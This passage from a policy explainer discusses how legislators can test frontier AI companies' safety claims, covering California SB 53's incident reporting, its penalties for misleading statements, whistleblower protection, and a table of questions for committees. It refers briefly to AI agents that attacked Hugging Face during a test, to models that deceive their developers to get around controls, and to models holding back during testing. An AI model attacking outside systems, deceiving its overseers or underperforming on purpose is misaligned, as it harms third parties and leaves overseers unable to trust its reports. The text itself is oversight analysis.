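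The definitions are also open to dispute. Among other incidents, SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test of hacking, not deception, so the exception for such tests probably doesn't apply. It is debatable whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, although OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

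Even when an incident clearly qualifies, the company has to work out when it discovered the incident. The 15 days might run from late May, when a team at OpenAI saw the first signs, or from July 19, more than seven weeks later, when the alert led staff to the agents. If a law starts the count only when senior managers understand a problem, a company has little reason to make sure they hear about it quickly.

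California's ban on misleading statements could help committees more than its incident reports. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That goes beyond perjury law, which did not cover Bronston's literally true answer. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A frontier company can easily afford that, but the publicity of a case might harm it more.

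### Protection for insiders

Some facts reach a committee only if an employee is willing to provide them. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a serious danger, and requires the largest companies to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees a worrying result does not qualify.

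The law also specifies who may receive the disclosure: the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act. It doesn't mention state legislators. An older California law protects employees who testify to a public body's inquiry, but only if they reasonably believe they are revealing a breach of the law. An employee who tells a committee in Sacramento about a test that was legal but far too easy could be protected by neither law.

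European Union whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for reports. British law recognizes MPs as proper recipients of a worker's disclosure only on subjects it assigns to a regulator or similar body, and Britain has no AI regulator. This is one example of the weak whistleblower protection that Byrne's committee listed among its ten gaps.

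A committee can make it easier for insiders to testify by subpoenaing them, as the New York council did with former employees, or by taking evidence in private. It can also use what they say to write a precise document request, then prove the point from the company's records without the insider having to appear.

### The safety claim again

An executive's claim that "we tested the model before release and it stayed below our danger threshold" left seven things unknown. A committee needs different tools to find them out, and it can learn some of them with very little compulsion.

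| What the committee needs to know | Mildest tool that could settle it | What might still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold | The company's published framework | Whether the threshold is sensible |
| Which version the company tested | A question for the record | How much the model changed afterwards |
| Which safeguards were on | A question for the record | Whether the model held back anyway |
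| How many trials it ran | A question for the record, checked against test records | Whether the trials resembled real attacks |
| How hard the testers tried | An outside evaluator who can repeat the test | What a better-funded attacker could do |
| Who saw the results | Internal messages, from a subpoena or an insider | What people said in person |
| What result would have stopped the release | Records of the release decision | Whether the company would do the same next time |

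The first four questions should be easy to answer. A company that took its own framework seriously would have the answers on file, and giving them would rarely help an attacker. Yet in August the House Democrats asked OpenAI for comparable facts about the models that attacked Hugging Face, and Casar was still waiting for answers after the company replied. Without a subpoena, a company can choose not to answer, so a committee that wants written answers may have to show that it is prepared to issue one.

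It is harder to judge from test records whether the testers made enough effort. If the records show that five biologists worked for 16 hours, an evaluator can check whether that was enough by running the test again with more time. The evaluator needs the same version of the model, without the safeguards if possible, and a scope that the company hasn't limited to the easy parts of the test.

A company may never have decided what would stop a launch, so its past decisions are the best evidence. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had made any recommendations that the board or the company rejected or failed to carry out, and asked to see them. If that committee ever advised delaying a model and the company released it anyway, senators would learn more about the real threshold from the minutes than from the published framework.
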